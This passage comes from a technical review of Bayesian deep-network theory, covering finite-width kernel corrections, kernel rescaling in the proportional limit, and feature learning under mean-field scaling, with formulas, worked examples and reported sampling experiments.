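S = Γ⁻¹ (yyᵀ/σₐ² − Γ) Γ⁻¹, with Γ = K₀ + (κ/σₐ²) I

The averages and covariances marked "prior" are taken over random networks of the actual width N, and m and n index the training examples. K belongs to the last hidden layer, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

The matrix σₐ²Γ equals σₐ²K₀ + κI, which is the label covariance predicted by the prior kernel, and yyᵀ contains the products of the actual labels. The bracket in S therefore compares the labels' second moment with its predicted value. If the two matched, the correction to the kernel would be zero. For a network with M outputs, yyᵀ becomes an average over the outputs and the whole correction is multiplied by M.

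In the one-example network, K₀ = 1, κ = 0 and σₐ² = 1, so Γ = 1 and S = y² − 1. The prior variance of the kernel is 2/N. Half the product of this variance and S is (y² − 1)/N, which is the shift found earlier.

The correction depends on the architecture only through K₀ and the prior statistics at width N, so its form is largely universal. In deep nonlinear networks, the prior average of K also differs from K₀ by an amount of order 1/N, but this difference doesn't depend on the labels and so isn't feature learning. When the noise κ is large, S is approximately −(σₐ²/κ)I, and the labels appear only in the next term, which is smaller by another factor of σₐ²/κ.

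For one nonlinear hidden layer, the covariance requires the average product of four activations, which has no closed form for ReLU or the error function. It simplifies if the training inputs are orthogonal. Without label noise, the similarity of examples m and n then shifts by yₘyₙ/(σₐ²N) for any odd activation function. Corti and colleagues find the same label pattern when P grows with N. With ReLU, each entry of the correction depends on all the labels, because the average activation isn't zero and all pairs of inputs therefore have a common similarity under the prior.

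Zavatone-Veth and colleagues state the general formula as a conjecture because they have no bound on the omitted terms. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* gives a separate derivation for fully connected networks at zero noise.

### Sampled networks

Deep linear networks provide the cleanest test. Let all the prior variances be 1, let X be the matrix of input similarities xₘ·xₙ/d, and let Y be the matrix of label products averaged over the M outputs. At zero noise, if X is invertible, the average kernel of hidden layer ℓ is

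K^(ℓ) ≈ X + (Mℓ/N)(Y − X)

With each layer, the similarities between examples shift slightly further from those of the inputs towards those of the labels. In a network with ten outputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, they have shifted 2% of the way by the second hidden layer.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues checked the finite-noise version by Langevin sampling on MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. In a linear network with two hidden layers and 5,000 images, the kernels' distance from K₀ fell as 1/N and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. The individual kernel entries also matched the predictions, with slight deviations at small widths. Linear convolutional networks trained on 50 images matched about equally well, with the number of channels serving as the width. Each figure came from a single network, sampled over roughly two million steps after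 a burn-in of similar length.

The paper analyzes the single nonlinear layer mathematically but doesn't test it experimentally. Its nonlinear experiment used three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and 1,000 images, a case for which no numerical prediction was available. When the three layers had equal widths, the kernels' departures from K₀ again fell roughly as 1/N. When the middle layer stayed narrow and the other two widened, the departure shrank in the first layer but hardly changed in the second and third. This pattern would be expected from the linear formula, which for unequal widths replaces ℓ/N with the sum of 1/width over all layers up to ℓ, but the experiment supports the formula only qualitatively.

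### Why prior fluctuations matter

Because of the covariance in the formula, the labels can move the kernel only in directions in which it already varies between random networks. Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) base their account of feature learning on this point in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*. They write the prior over outputs as a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each kernel that the hidden layers might produce. The labels then shift the mixture's weight towards kernels under which they are more probable, so the kernel can change more when the prior covers a wider range of kernels.

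Deep networks have especially large kernel fluctuations near a critical point, the boundary between an ordered and a chaotic phase. Differences between inputs fade from layer to layer in the ordered phase, where the weight variance is small, while similar inputs grow apart in the chaotic phase, where it is large. Fischer and colleagues find that feature learning peaks away from this boundary, although one might expect it to peak there because that is where a change in one layer most affects distant layers.

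In their first-order theory, the force on an early layer's kernel is the product of two factors. The first is an error signal at the output, which has the same form as S and compares the label products with the output kernel. The second is the fraction of this signal that remains after it passes back through the layers. If each layer passes on 80% of the signal, about 1% remains after twenty layers, whereas 98% per layer leaves about two thirds. The second factor is larger near the critical point, but the error signal grows as the weight variance falls, because the output kernel shrinks relative to the labels. As a result, the product peaks at a weight variance well below the critical one.

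Fischer and colleagues tested this on a noisy XOR task, in which the class depends on whether two features agree. The networks had twenty hidden layers of 500 neurons and only 12 training examples. As the weight variance fell from above the critical value of about 1.38, the sampled kernels tended to align better with the labels, up to the predicted peak. At variances below the peak, alignment dropped suddenly as gradients began to vanish. The alignment measure ignores the overall scale of the kernel, so these changes reflect kernel adaptation rather than rescaling. In shallower XOR networks, adaptation increased with more data and with fewer neurons, as the theory predicts, though the theory's numerical predictions became less accurate in both cases. Networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 3 showed a similar peak.

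Reducing only the readout variance also strengthens adaptation, because the label term in S is divided by σₐ². If the reduction does not depend on N, the effect still vanishes as N grows.

### What happens to the test error

A first-order change in the kernel need not make the predictions better. For linear networks at zero noise, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues find that the mean prediction stays exactly where kernel regression puts it. Only the spread of predictions changes. With L hidden layers and one output, its variance is multiplied by

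1 + (LP/N)(ν − 1), with ν = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/(σₐ²P)

The number ν is about 1 when the labels are as large as the prior predicts. With two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, 100 examples and ν = 1.5, the variance is 10% higher than at infinite width, so a single network drawn from the posterior does slightly worse than an infinitely wide one. If ν is below 1, the narrower network does better. In both cases, the squared error of the prediction averaged over the whole posterior doesn't change to first order.

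Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, derive the same factor for some nonlinear networks. Their activation functions are closer to linear in deeper networks, which keeps the combined nonlinearity of all the layers moderate. The mean again equals that of the infinite-width kernel at first order. They take depth and width to infinity together before letting P grow, and they assume fewer examples than input dimensions.

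Their work also covers the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels. In linear networks, to first order, extra depth never lowers the evidence. With ReLU-type activations, orthogonal inputs and labels that sum to zero, the nonlinearity adds a negative term, so extra depth can lower it.

Even when finite width reduces the test error, feature learning may contribute little to the improvement. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan compare fully trained linear networks with networks whose hidden layers are frozen at random values, using data from a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs. The two kinds of network have the same test error at first order in P/N. Training the hidden layers first reduces the error at second order, by an amount proportional to L(L + 1)(P/N)².

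Their formulas allow a direct comparison. Take one hidden layer, noiseless labels, P/d = 0.8, ten neurons per example, and a prior variance twice what the teacher calls for. On a scale where a network that always outputs zero has error 1, the results are:

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Infinite width | 0.600 |
| Ten neurons per example, hidden layer frozen | 0.582 |
| Ten neurons per example, all layers trained | 0.581 |

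Nearly all of the fall in error from 0.600 to 0.581 comes from having fewer neurons. The frozen network gets this gain too, so feature learning explains little of it. The calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, though simulations agree with it. Linear networks are also a poor setting for finding benefits from feature learning, because all their layers together still compute a linear function.

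### Where the expansion breaks down

The factor LP/N in the variance means that a large width alone doesn't make the corrections small. The tiny corrections to the kernel's entries also add up, because they share the label pattern. With orthogonal inputs and labels of ±1, they total ℓ(P − 1)/N along the label vector in layer ℓ of a linear network. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1,000 examples, this total is about 3 in the third layer, where the original kernel has the value 1, so the correction can't be treated as small.

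The same combination appears in exact calculations. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) shows that the posterior of a wide, deep linear network depends on depth, width and data set size only through an effective depth, which is LP/N when the layers have equal widths. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) finds that LP/N also controls the first correction for a cubic activation function. Fischer and colleagues likewise say that their approximate solution for nonlinear networks is strictly valid only when P/N is much less than 1.

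A problem can be easier than its number of examples suggests. The linear network tested on 5,000 digits had only 100 input coordinates, so it could fit at most 100 independent directions, which probably explains why first-order theory worked so well there.

A different problem is that the expansion is built from the lazy solution. In a linear network, the label term along an eigenvector of K₀ with eigenvalue s carries the factor

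(s/(s + λ))², with λ = κ/σₐ²

Kernel regression with K₀ barely learns directions in which s is much smaller than λ. At s = λ/10 the factor is 0.008, so the first-order correction is also negligible there, even though a different kernel would help most in these directions. If K₀ is badly suited to a task, the correction can easily be too weak to compensate.

More terms would extend the range of the expansion, but they would still describe only networks near the lazy solution. There could be a second group of networks, far from K₀. Suppose its total posterior probability relative to the lazy group is e^(G − cN), where G is the second group's advantage in fitting the data and c is a positive penalty per neuron. For fixed G, this ratio vanishes faster than any power of 1/N as N grows, so it contributes zero to every term of the series. Yet if G exceeds cN in an actual network, the second group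 holds most of the probability. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss such non-perturbative effects.

One way around this is to compare values of the objective over the whole range of kernels, as Papagiannouli and colleagues do when they optimise the kernel and the predictor together. But a distant solution may also differ in what its individual neurons do. Specialisation is an example, and Rubin and colleagues treat it as a separate pattern from the lazy one.

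## Data sets that grow with the width: rescaled kernels

The expansion in 1/N becomes unreliable when the number of examples approaches the width. In the proportional limit, where the load α = P/N stays fixed as N grows, the misfit to the labels and the prior's penalty for unusual weights both grow in proportion to N, so neither is a small correction to the other. Li and Sompolinsky solved this limit exactly for linear networks of any depth in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020). With one hidden layer, the solution takes a few lines to derive.

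### One number from the readout weights

Let φ(z) = z, and use standard scaling with σₐ² = 1. So far the approach has been to fix the hidden weights and average over the readout weights. Here the reverse is easier. For given readout weights, the output is a sum of independent Gaussians under the prior, one for each neuron. The outputs on the training inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian with covariance QK₀, where K₀ is the matrix of input similarities xₘ·xₙ/d and

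Q = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ²

The N readout weights affect this covariance only through their mean square. Under the prior, Q is close to 1, and the probability of any other value falls as exp{−(N/2)(Q − 1 − ln Q)}. If the network has to fit the labels exactly, their likelihood contributes a further factor:

exp{−(P/2)(s/Q + ln Q)}, with s = yᵀK₀⁻¹y/P

The number s is the ν of the first-order theory. It is about 1 for labels as large as the prior predicts, and doubling such labels raises it to 4. Multiply the two factors, set the derivative with respect to Q to zero, and the result is a quadratic equation:

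Q² − (1 − α)Q − αs = 0

Both exponents are proportional to N, so the posterior of Q concentrates at the positive root, which is √s at α = 1. In general, Q lies between 1, its prior value, and s, the value that would maximise the likelihood of the labels. Labels with s = 1 therefore leave Q at 1 at every load. For s = 4, Q is 1.23 at a load of 0.1, 2 at a load of 1, and 3.26 at a load of 10.

At small loads the root is approximately 1 + α(s − 1), which agrees with the first-order theory. At α = 1 and s = 4 this formula gives 4, but the root is 2. Adding higher-order terms would not fix the error, because for s = 4 the series in powers of α converges only up to a load of about 0.07. The solution still changes smoothly as the load increases. Every term in its series is an ordinary finite-width correction, and the equation for Q effectively sums them all.

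Li and Sompolinsky treat deeper networks by integrating out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each step leaves behind a single scalar. With L hidden layers of equal width, the output covariance becomes Q^L K₀, where

1 − Q = α(1 − s/Q^L)

The effect grows with depth. For s = 4 and a load of 0.1, the overall factor Q^L rises from 1.23 with one hidden layer to about 2.2 with ten, and it approaches 4 as depth increases. A finite load can also stabilise very deep networks. If every weight variance is twice the value assumed here, the output kernel of an infinitely wide network doubles with each layer, so it is about a thousand times larger after ten. In the proportional limit, the posterior keeps the factor finite at any depth if the load exceeds one half.

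The derivation assumes nothing about how the inputs or labels are distributed, but a linear network can fit arbitrary labels exactly only if there are fewer examples than input coordinates (P < d). The load α can still exceed 1. A random hidden layer with fewer neurons than examples generally cannot fit the labels with any readout weights, so the hidden weights have to change. Even so, Q and the mean and variance of the predictions all vary smoothly as α passes through 1.

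### The effect on predictions

Once Q is known, the network predicts exactly as kernel regression with QK₀ does. With label noise of variance κ, the mean prediction is

f̄(x) = k₀(x)ᵀ (K₀ + (κ/Q) I)⁻¹ y

At zero noise, Q cancels out of the predictive mean, which is the same as at infinite width. The predictive variance is Q times as large, so in the example with Q = 2 the error bars are 41% wider. Li and Sompolinsky show that the test error of a single sampled network therefore changes monotonically with width, in the direction the first-order theory gives.

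With noise, the factor also affects the mean, because it changes the ridge from κ to κ/Q. For example, if a component of the labels lies along an eigenvector of K₀ with eigenvalue κ, the infinitely wide network recovers half of it, whereas a network with Q = 2 recovers two thirds. Halving the assumed noise in ordinary kernel regression would have the same effect.

The equation for Q changes as well:

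Q − 1 = (1/N) yᵀ QK₀ (QK₀ + κI)⁻² y − (1/N) tr[QK₀ (QK₀ + κI)⁻¹]

Without noise, the trace equals P. With noise, it is roughly the number of eigenvalues of K₀ that exceed κ/Q. If 1,000 images have only 50 such eigenvalues, the images affect Q in a network of 1,000 neurons about as much as a load of 0.05 would. So P/N can greatly overstate how far a network is from its infinite-width limit, at least in its predictions.

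### From linear networks to deep nonlinear ones

Li and Sompolinsky also tried their formula on ReLU networks by replacing the linear kernel with the ReLU prior kernel. They did not derive this step, but based it on the observation that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) reports that the replacement worked surprisingly well for about a hundred examples and fewer than five layers. The paper also describes how Pacelli and colleagues (2023) then derived a one-number theory for a single hidden layer with a general activation function. That derivation treats certain sums over the training examples as Gaussian, and its justification is informal. Neither work convincingly explained why the same reduction should hold in deep nonlinear networks.

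Baglioni and colleagues propose one, based on how kernels fluctuate under the prior. In a linear network, each layer's kernel is an average of N products of Gaussian vectors, once the kernel of the layer below is given. Statisticians call such a random matrix a Wishart matrix. If K is a Wishart matrix with mean K̄, and v is any fixed vector, then the ratio

vᵀKv / vᵀK̄v

is distributed like the average of N squared standard normal numbers, whatever v and K̄ are. The prior over outputs depends on K only through expressions of the form vᵀKv, so a random P-by-P matrix can be replaced by one random number.

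In a nonlinear network the kernels are not Wishart matrices. Baglioni and colleagues assume that they behave as if they were for the vectors v that contribute most to the posterior. They call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz, an ansatz being an assumed form for a solution. Each of the L hidden layers then contributes one factor qₗ. The output kernel is q₁q₂…q_L K₀, where K₀ is now the prior kernel of the deep network at the output, and the factors minimise

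Σₗ (qₗ − ln qₗ) + (1/N) ln det(qK₀ + κI) + (1/N) yᵀ(qK₀ + κI)⁻¹y

with q standing for the product of all L factors. For linear networks this reproduces the exact result, and for ReLU it reproduces Li and Sompolinsky's guess.

The theory also neglects a shift of order 1/N in the average kernel at each nonlinear layer, and it assumes that both data terms above approach definite limits as the data set grows. ReLU neurons have a positive average activation, which strictly requires a more complicated random matrix. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the difference disappears in the proportional limit, and they could detect it numerically only in data sets of about 50 examples.

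The ansatz has to be accurate for kernels that are quite improbable under the prior. In a layer of 200 neurons, qₗ has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, but the posterior can move it much further from 1. Baglioni and colleagues therefore measured the probability of extreme values of q in random networks by sampling the tails directly. The ansatz was fairly accurate for error-function networks, although very large values were slightly rarer than it predicts. The discrepancies were larger for ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers, where extreme values in both tails were more common than predicted.

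### Comparison with sampled posteriors

The most extensive tests compare the predicted training and test errors with those of sampled networks. Baglioni and colleagues used networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, and up to 500 examples with label noise of variance 0.1. The tasks were to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, to distinguish cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and to fit a linear function of Gaussian inputs. They ran Langevin sampling for about ten million steps per network and checked the results with a second sampler that has no step-size error.

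They score the theory by how much of the mean-square difference between sampled networks and the infinite-width prediction it explains. The scores for test error are 95% for error-function networks and 97% for ReLU networks, and those for training error are 99% and 98%. High scores are easier to achieve where the infinite-width prediction is very poor, as it is for deep ReLU networks on Gaussian data. The theory also captures a change in the sign of the correction. In some of these ReLU networks, the infinite-width prediction moves from one side of the sampled error to the other at about three layers. A first-order correction proportional to LP/N can't change sign with depth, but the one-number theory crosses the infinite-width curve where the samples do.

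Deviations appeared when both depth and load were large. On Gaussian data at a load of 2.5, the predictions gradually worsened with depth. For error-function networks, the error in the predicted test loss never exceeded 5–8%. Small errors in the assumed fluctuations may accumulate from layer to layer, which would fit the good agreement at one hidden layer.

The other deviation was a sudden drop in training and test errors at six or more hidden layers, where the theory predicted a smooth curve. It occurred in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a load of 2.5 and noise of 0.01. The drop became sharper when Baglioni and colleagues increased N and P together, so it is unlikely to disappear in the limit. It also appeared with four different samplers. In each run, the errors first settled on a plateau that matched the theory, sometimes for millions of updates, and then fell to a lower level.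 Baglioni and colleagues never saw a network return to the plateau, and they know of no mechanism for the transition.

This makes the good agreement elsewhere harder to interpret, because a researcher who had stopped sampling on the plateau would have counted these networks as further successes of the theory. The rescaled kernel describes a state where the sampler can stay for a very long time, but these networks have a better state, which the posterior seems to favour.

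Hanin and Jiang support a narrower claim more rigorously. They prove that, to first order in LP/N, the predictive posterior of their deep, nearly linear networks is that of a data-dependent kernel method. Their proof doesn't extend to the large effective depths where the abrupt transition appears.

### Several outputs and convolutional layers

The kernel is rescaled by a single factor, Q, because the network has a single output and no spatial structure. With D outputs, the D-by-D covariance matrix of the readout weights replaces Q. Li and Sompolinsky show that at zero noise this matrix has the same eigenvectors as YᵀK₀⁻¹Y/P, where Y contains the labels for all the outputs. Each of its eigenvalues solves the same equation as before, with the corresponding eigenvalue of YᵀK₀⁻¹Y/P in place of s.

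If a linear network with one hidden layer has two outputs with identical labels, each with s = 1, the label matrix has eigenvalues 2, for the sum of the outputs, and 0, for their difference. At a load of one half, the equation gives factors of 1.28 and 0.5. Predictions at a new input therefore become more uncertain for the sum of the outputs and less uncertain for their difference. The predictions for the two outputs have a correlation of 0.44, whereas at infinite width the correlation would be zero however often the labels agreed. With label noise, the mean predictions also become linked, so the labels for one output can help predict the other.

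Baglioni and colleagues tested the deep nonlinear version on all ten classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. With 250 neurons per layer and 500 examples, the predicted squared error on test images was within 5% of the sampled value for up to five hidden layers. Increasing the depth from one layer to five raised a classifier's training accuracy from 93% to over 99% but lowered its test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%, and the theory predicted both trends.

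In a convolutional network, every channel applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. If a dense readout follows, the infinite-width kernel compares each position in one image with the same position in the other and gives all positions equal weight. At finite load, this becomes

K(x, x′) = (1/p) Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ(x, x′)

where p is the number of positions, Θᵢⱼ is the prior similarity between position i in one image and position j in the other, and q is a matrix that depends on the labels. The posterior can therefore give more weight to informative positions and can compare different positions with each other. Aiudi and colleagues found this for one convolutional layer. Baglioni and colleagues extend it to several, where the matrix assigns weights to pairs of paths through the layers.

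Unlike a common factor, these weights don't cancel from the noiseless mean prediction. When Baglioni and colleagues trained convolutional networks to distinguish pullovers from coats with 500 examples, finite width shifted the mean predictions for individual images appreciably, and the theory reproduced much of the pattern. The shifts did not help, since networks with fewer channels had a lower training error but a higher test error. In a ten-class version, the theory overestimated many of the shifts.

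A convolutional network can thus change which inputs it treats as similar, but only by reweighting comparisons already in its architecture. This resembles Neal's use of random variances for input coordinates, except that the reweighting here comes from finite width and doesn't require a change to the prior.

### What happens in the hidden layer

In a linear network with one hidden layer, Q is a property of the readout weights and gives no direct information about the hidden layer. Li and Sompolinsky calculate the posterior average of the hidden-layer kernel separately. At zero noise it is

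K = (1 − 1/N) K₀ + yyᵀ/(NQ)

To leading order, each entry of K keeps its prior value, although the label terms add up along y. But the average of K⁻¹, on which kernel regression depends, is K₀⁻¹/(1 − α) to leading order, which is twice the inverse of the prior kernel at a load of α = 1/2. This change comes from random fluctuations of K, not from the labels, so even a large difference in the inverse kernel is not evidence of feature learning.

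The hidden weights do respond to the labels. Let b be the shortest vector for which b·x fits every training label. To produce this function with readout weights of mean square Q, each neuron's input weights acquire an extra component aᵢb/(Q√N). This component is small, but so is the prior spread of the weights along any single direction. Averaged over neurons, the posterior variance of the input weights along b is larger than the prior variance by the factor

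1 + αs/Q

At a load of 1, the factor is 3 for s = 4 and 2 for s = 1. When s = 1, Q stays at 1 and the predictions are exactly those of an infinitely wide network, even though the hidden weights vary twice as much along the learned direction as they did under the prior. All the neurons share this change, so it isn't specialisation.

Corti and colleagues calculate the corresponding quantities for nonlinear networks. With 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and error-function activations, they find that correlations between a neuron's input weights grow almost linearly with the load. At a load of 2, some are no longer negligible compared with the prior variance. Li and Sompolinsky, by contrast, describe the changes in the weight covariance as corrections of order 1/N. The two statements are compatible because they can describe different cases and different measures of change. When d grows with N and the inputs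 have no special structure, each entry of the covariance changes very little, but the changes add up along the direction b. Correlated inputs such as images can make single entries change noticeably too.

Corti and colleagues also follow the squared distance between the average hidden-layer responses to two classes. For labels of ±1 and equally large classes, the posterior adds approximately

(f̄₊ − f̄₋)²/Q

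to the prior distance, where f̄₊ and f̄₋ are the average predictions for the two classes of training examples. At zero noise these are +1 and −1, so the added term is 4/Q. In a linear network with orthogonal inputs, K₀ = I and α = 1, this doubles the squared distance from 4 to 8, again without any change in the predictions.

A network that fits random labels exactly also has f̄₊ = 1 and f̄₋ = −1, so the formula gives it an added separation of 4/Q too. The separation alone is therefore not evidence that the network has found something meaningful in the images. To distinguish the cases, Corti and colleagues vary the noise. For 1,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, the distance first rises with the noise and then falls. Randomising the labels almost removes this peak, and lowering the load makes it less prominent.

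A likely reason is that fitting the hardest examples requires a large Q, which reduces the added term. With a little noise, Q can be smaller while the average predictions for the two classes stay well apart. More noise then shrinks the predictions. With random labels there are few easy examples, so the predictions shrink as soon as Q does. Corti and colleagues relate the peak to the observation that, during gradient descent, the two classes first separate and then move closer again while the network learns the last difficult examples.

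The results are less clear for some data sets. For handwritten zeros and ones, the prior kernel already groups the images by class, and its contribution dominates the distance. The measure is most useful when the prior kernel is only weakly related to the labels.

### Whether a rescaled kernel is feature learning

There is a good case that rescaling the kernel is not feature learning, since in the simplest example the factor comes from the readout layer. The infinitely wide network whose readout weights share one random variance also has a rescaled kernel, and its hidden layer does not change. The finite linear network differs mainly in that Q is random because the network has only N readout weights.

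A rescaled kernel also offers little beyond what ordinary kernel regression can achieve by adjusting the ridge. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023) study labels generated by a deep network with random weights, and find that kernel regression with the best ridge reaches the lowest test error any method could achieve when the numbers of examples, neurons and input coordinates grow in proportion. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) prove a related reduction of deep networks to linear models, with an error bound that grows in proportion to depth and shrinks as 1/√N. Learned features cannot improve predictions in these settings, but both results concern random teachers, whose labels have no simple hidden structure for a network to find.

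The argument for the opposite view is that a rescaled kernel and an adapted one can describe the same network. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) derives both descriptions from one posterior. Keeping only the squared length of the readout weight vector and integrating out the rest gives the rescaling theory. Keeping the average training error on each of the P examples instead gives a theory in which the kernel changes in particular directions. The choice of variables determines which kernel changes a theory can represent, and the first theory can only rescale the kernel because it keeps a single scalar.

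The two theories agree on the mean prediction of a linear network. Without noise, the label term in the kernel cancels from the mean, as in the linear example of van Meegen and Sompolinsky. Rubin and colleagues show that, with noise, the term's effect on the mean reduces to a common factor. Under standard scaling, this reduction requires the proportional limit, where certain fluctuation terms become negligible. They checked the theories on linear networks with 100 neurons and 80 examples. The directional theory predicted too small a test error until they added the leading fluctuation terms, after which it agreed with both the sampled networks and the rescaling theory. The directional theory gives more detail, but it requires solving P coupled equations instead of one.

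A successful rescaling theory is therefore weak evidence that the hidden layers have stayed the same. For example, Baglioni and colleagues used the smaller readout scale of the mean-field limit to train ReLU networks with four hidden layers on 1,000 images of cars and planes. With 4,000 neurons per layer, the sampled kernel of the last hidden layer had a strong block for each class. The kernel in their theory was the prior kernel multiplied by 0.119, so it had no such blocks, but it still predicted the test error well. The networks did much better than those with standard scaling, but almost all of the improvement came from a lower predictive variance.

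The two descriptions do not always agree. Rubin and colleagues find that in linear networks with mean-field scaling, the covariance of the outputs adapts to task-relevant directions, which a common factor cannot reproduce. This need not conflict with the result of Baglioni and colleagues, who average the variance over test images, because an average can be right even when the variance in one direction is wrong. In nonlinear networks, Rubin and colleagues find that even the mean predictions can differ. Their directional theory correctly predicts that some networks need far fewer examples than the prior kernel does, and rescaling that kernel cannot explain the difference.

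## A smaller readout scale: feature learning that survives infinite width

Under standard scaling, each entry of the kernel gains a label term of order 1/N, which matters only if there are enough examples for these terms to add up. Mean-field scaling makes the terms larger by dividing the sum over neurons by N instead of √N. To output 3, a network with 1,000 neurons then needs weights that would give 95 under standard scaling. Such weights are extremely rare under the prior, and they become rarer as the network gets wider. In *Mean field sequence*, an introduction for people who study the internals of trained networks, Dmitry and Lauren attribute the rigidity of the lazy limit to how theorists take the limit, particularly how they scale the weight penalty, rather than to infinite width alone.

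### Two costs that both grow with width

For frozen hidden weights, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian with covariance σₐ²K/N. Let the label noise shrink at the same rate, so that its variance is κ = τ/N for some constant τ. The misfit term in D(K) then becomes N times larger, while the determinant term changes only by a constant. At fixed P, to leading order,

−ln p(K | data) ≈ N { γ(K) + ½ yᵀ(σₐ²K + τI)⁻¹y } + constant

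where γ(K) is the same rarity cost per neuron as before. In the lazy limit only the rarity cost had the factor N, so it overwhelmed the data. Now both terms have it. Extra width concentrates the posterior more tightly around the kernel that minimises their sum, but it does not move that kernel towards K₀.

In the one-example network, with f = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ and no noise, the sum in braces is

½(k − 1 − ln k) + y²/(2k)

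and setting its derivative to zero gives

k² − k = y²

For y = 3 the solution is k = 3.54. At the prior value, k = 1, the sum is 4.5, all of it misfit. At k = 3.54 the sum is 1.91, with 0.64 from the rarity term and 1.27 from misfit. The width does not appear in the equation, and the infinite-width limit is accurate even for tiny networks. With 10 neurons, the exact posterior mean of k is 3.53. With 1,000 neurons, k varies by only about 0.06 from one sampled network to the next, so the change from the prior value would be visible in a single sample, unlike the shift of 0.008 under standard scaling.

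Under standard scaling, the determinant term makes the kernel shrink when the label is below 1 in absolute value. Here that term is negligible, so any non-zero label makes k larger. An expansion around the lazy solution is of little use for y = 3. To first order it gives k = 1 + y² = 10, and the full series in powers of y² converges only for labels below one half in absolute value.

The change is visible in individual neurons too. Each pair (aᵢ, wᵢ) follows the density

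p(a, w) ∝ exp(−½a² − ½w² + t a w), with t = y/k

which is the prior multiplied by a factor that favours weights of the same sign. For y = 3, both weights have variance 3.54 and their correlation is 0.85. Under standard scaling with 1,000 neurons, a correlation of about 0.095 was enough. All the neurons follow the same distribution, so this is feature learning as measured by the kernel and by the weights, without any specialisation.

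### Why the noise must shrink too

If κ stayed constant instead, fitting the labels perfectly rather than outputting zero would raise the log likelihood by only |y|²/(2κ), which is 4.5 for y = 3 and κ = 1. But producing an output of 3 lowers the log prior probability by at least 1.91 per neuron, even when the hidden layer adapts optimally. With 1,000 neurons the reduction is about 1,900, so the posterior would stay close to the prior and the network's output would be close to zero. Lauditi and colleagues rescale the loss for this reason.

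The same condition follows from Langevin sampling. Under mean-field scaling, changing one weight changes the output by order 1/N, so the loss gradient for each weight is also of order 1/N. The strength of weight decay is proportional to κ. If κ does not shrink as 1/N, weight decay outweighs the loss gradient in every wide network.

The scaling and the noise have to change together. The table gives the kernel and the mean prediction for the one-example network with y = 3 and N = 1,000.

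| Scaling | Noise variance κ | Kernel k | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Standard | 1/N | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Mean-field | 1/N | 2.76 | 2.20 |

Only the last network has a noticeably different kernel. If its hidden layer had kept the prior kernel, it would have predicted 1.50. So when there is noise, even a linear network can change its mean prediction by enlarging the kernel.

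This can mislead experimenters. Someone who sets κ = 0.001 in a mean-field network with 1,000 neurons gets the results in the last row of the table. If they then widen the network to 100,000 neurons without changing κ, k falls to 1.001 and the prediction to 0.03. The network has stopped fitting the data, but a plot of the kernel against width would look like a return to the lazy regime.

Noise of variance 1/N is equivalent to observing every example N times with noise of variance 1. The number of distinct examples stays fixed, but the weight of evidence grows with the network, much as it does in the proportional limit. This is a peculiar statement of belief, because noise is normally a property of the data and shouldn't depend on how many neurons the modeller uses. The prior also describes the labels badly. In the last row of the table, the average likelihood of the label under the prior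 falls roughly as e^(−1.57N). Standard scaling would score much better on the usual Bayesian criterion for comparing models, so the case for mean-field scaling has to rest on how the posterior behaves or on the scaling's resemblance to the way people train networks.

### The large-deviation theorem

Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the posterior selects a new kernel. This is consistent with the proofs by Hron and colleagues that wide posteriors become lazy, because the two results concern different scalings.

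The network in the theorem starts out with standard scaling. Papagiannouli and colleagues then divide its outputs by √N, and they weight each set of outputs h by

exp{ −(N/2) Σₘ [h(xₘ) − yₘ]² }

The division changes the factor in front of the sum over neurons from N^(−1/2) to 1/N, which is mean-field scaling. The weight is a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance 1/N. They call it a tempered likelihood, meaning a likelihood raised to a power, here N. The set-up is therefore the one above with τ = 1.

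The theorem covers the outputs on any finite set of training and test inputs, for networks of any depth. The posterior probability that the outputs lie near h falls as e^(−N·I(h)), with

I(h) = min over K of { ½ Σₘ [h(xₘ) − yₘ]² + ½ hᵀK⁻¹h + γ(K) } + constant

where K now includes the test inputs and, in a deep network, γ(K) is the cheapest total over the layers below. The first term measures the misfit, the second how improbable the outputs are given the kernel, and the third how improbable the kernel is. For a fixed K, the best h is the kernel regression prediction. Substituting it leaves ½ yᵀ(K + I)⁻¹y + γ(K), with K in the first term restricted to the training inputs, which is the cost derived above.

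The best kernel differs from K₀ whenever the labels are not all zero, except in the trivial case of a constant activation function, where the kernel cannot vary. The rarity cost is at its minimum at K₀, so a small change in the kernel barely raises it. Enlarging the kernel along the labels always reduces the misfit, so a small enough change in that direction lowers the total. The best kernel may still be close to K₀. With y = 0.1, for example, the one-example network has k = 1.0025.

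In the units of standard scaling, the theorem's labels are √N times y, so they grow with N, whereas the lazy result assumes fixed labels. The lazy result's bound still holds, so conditioning on data can raise an event's probability by at most a factor of 1/Z. But the bound is no longer restrictive, because Z can shrink faster than the event's prior probability. For y = 3, the prior probability that k is near 2.76 falls as e^(−0.37N), while Z falls as e^(−1.57N).

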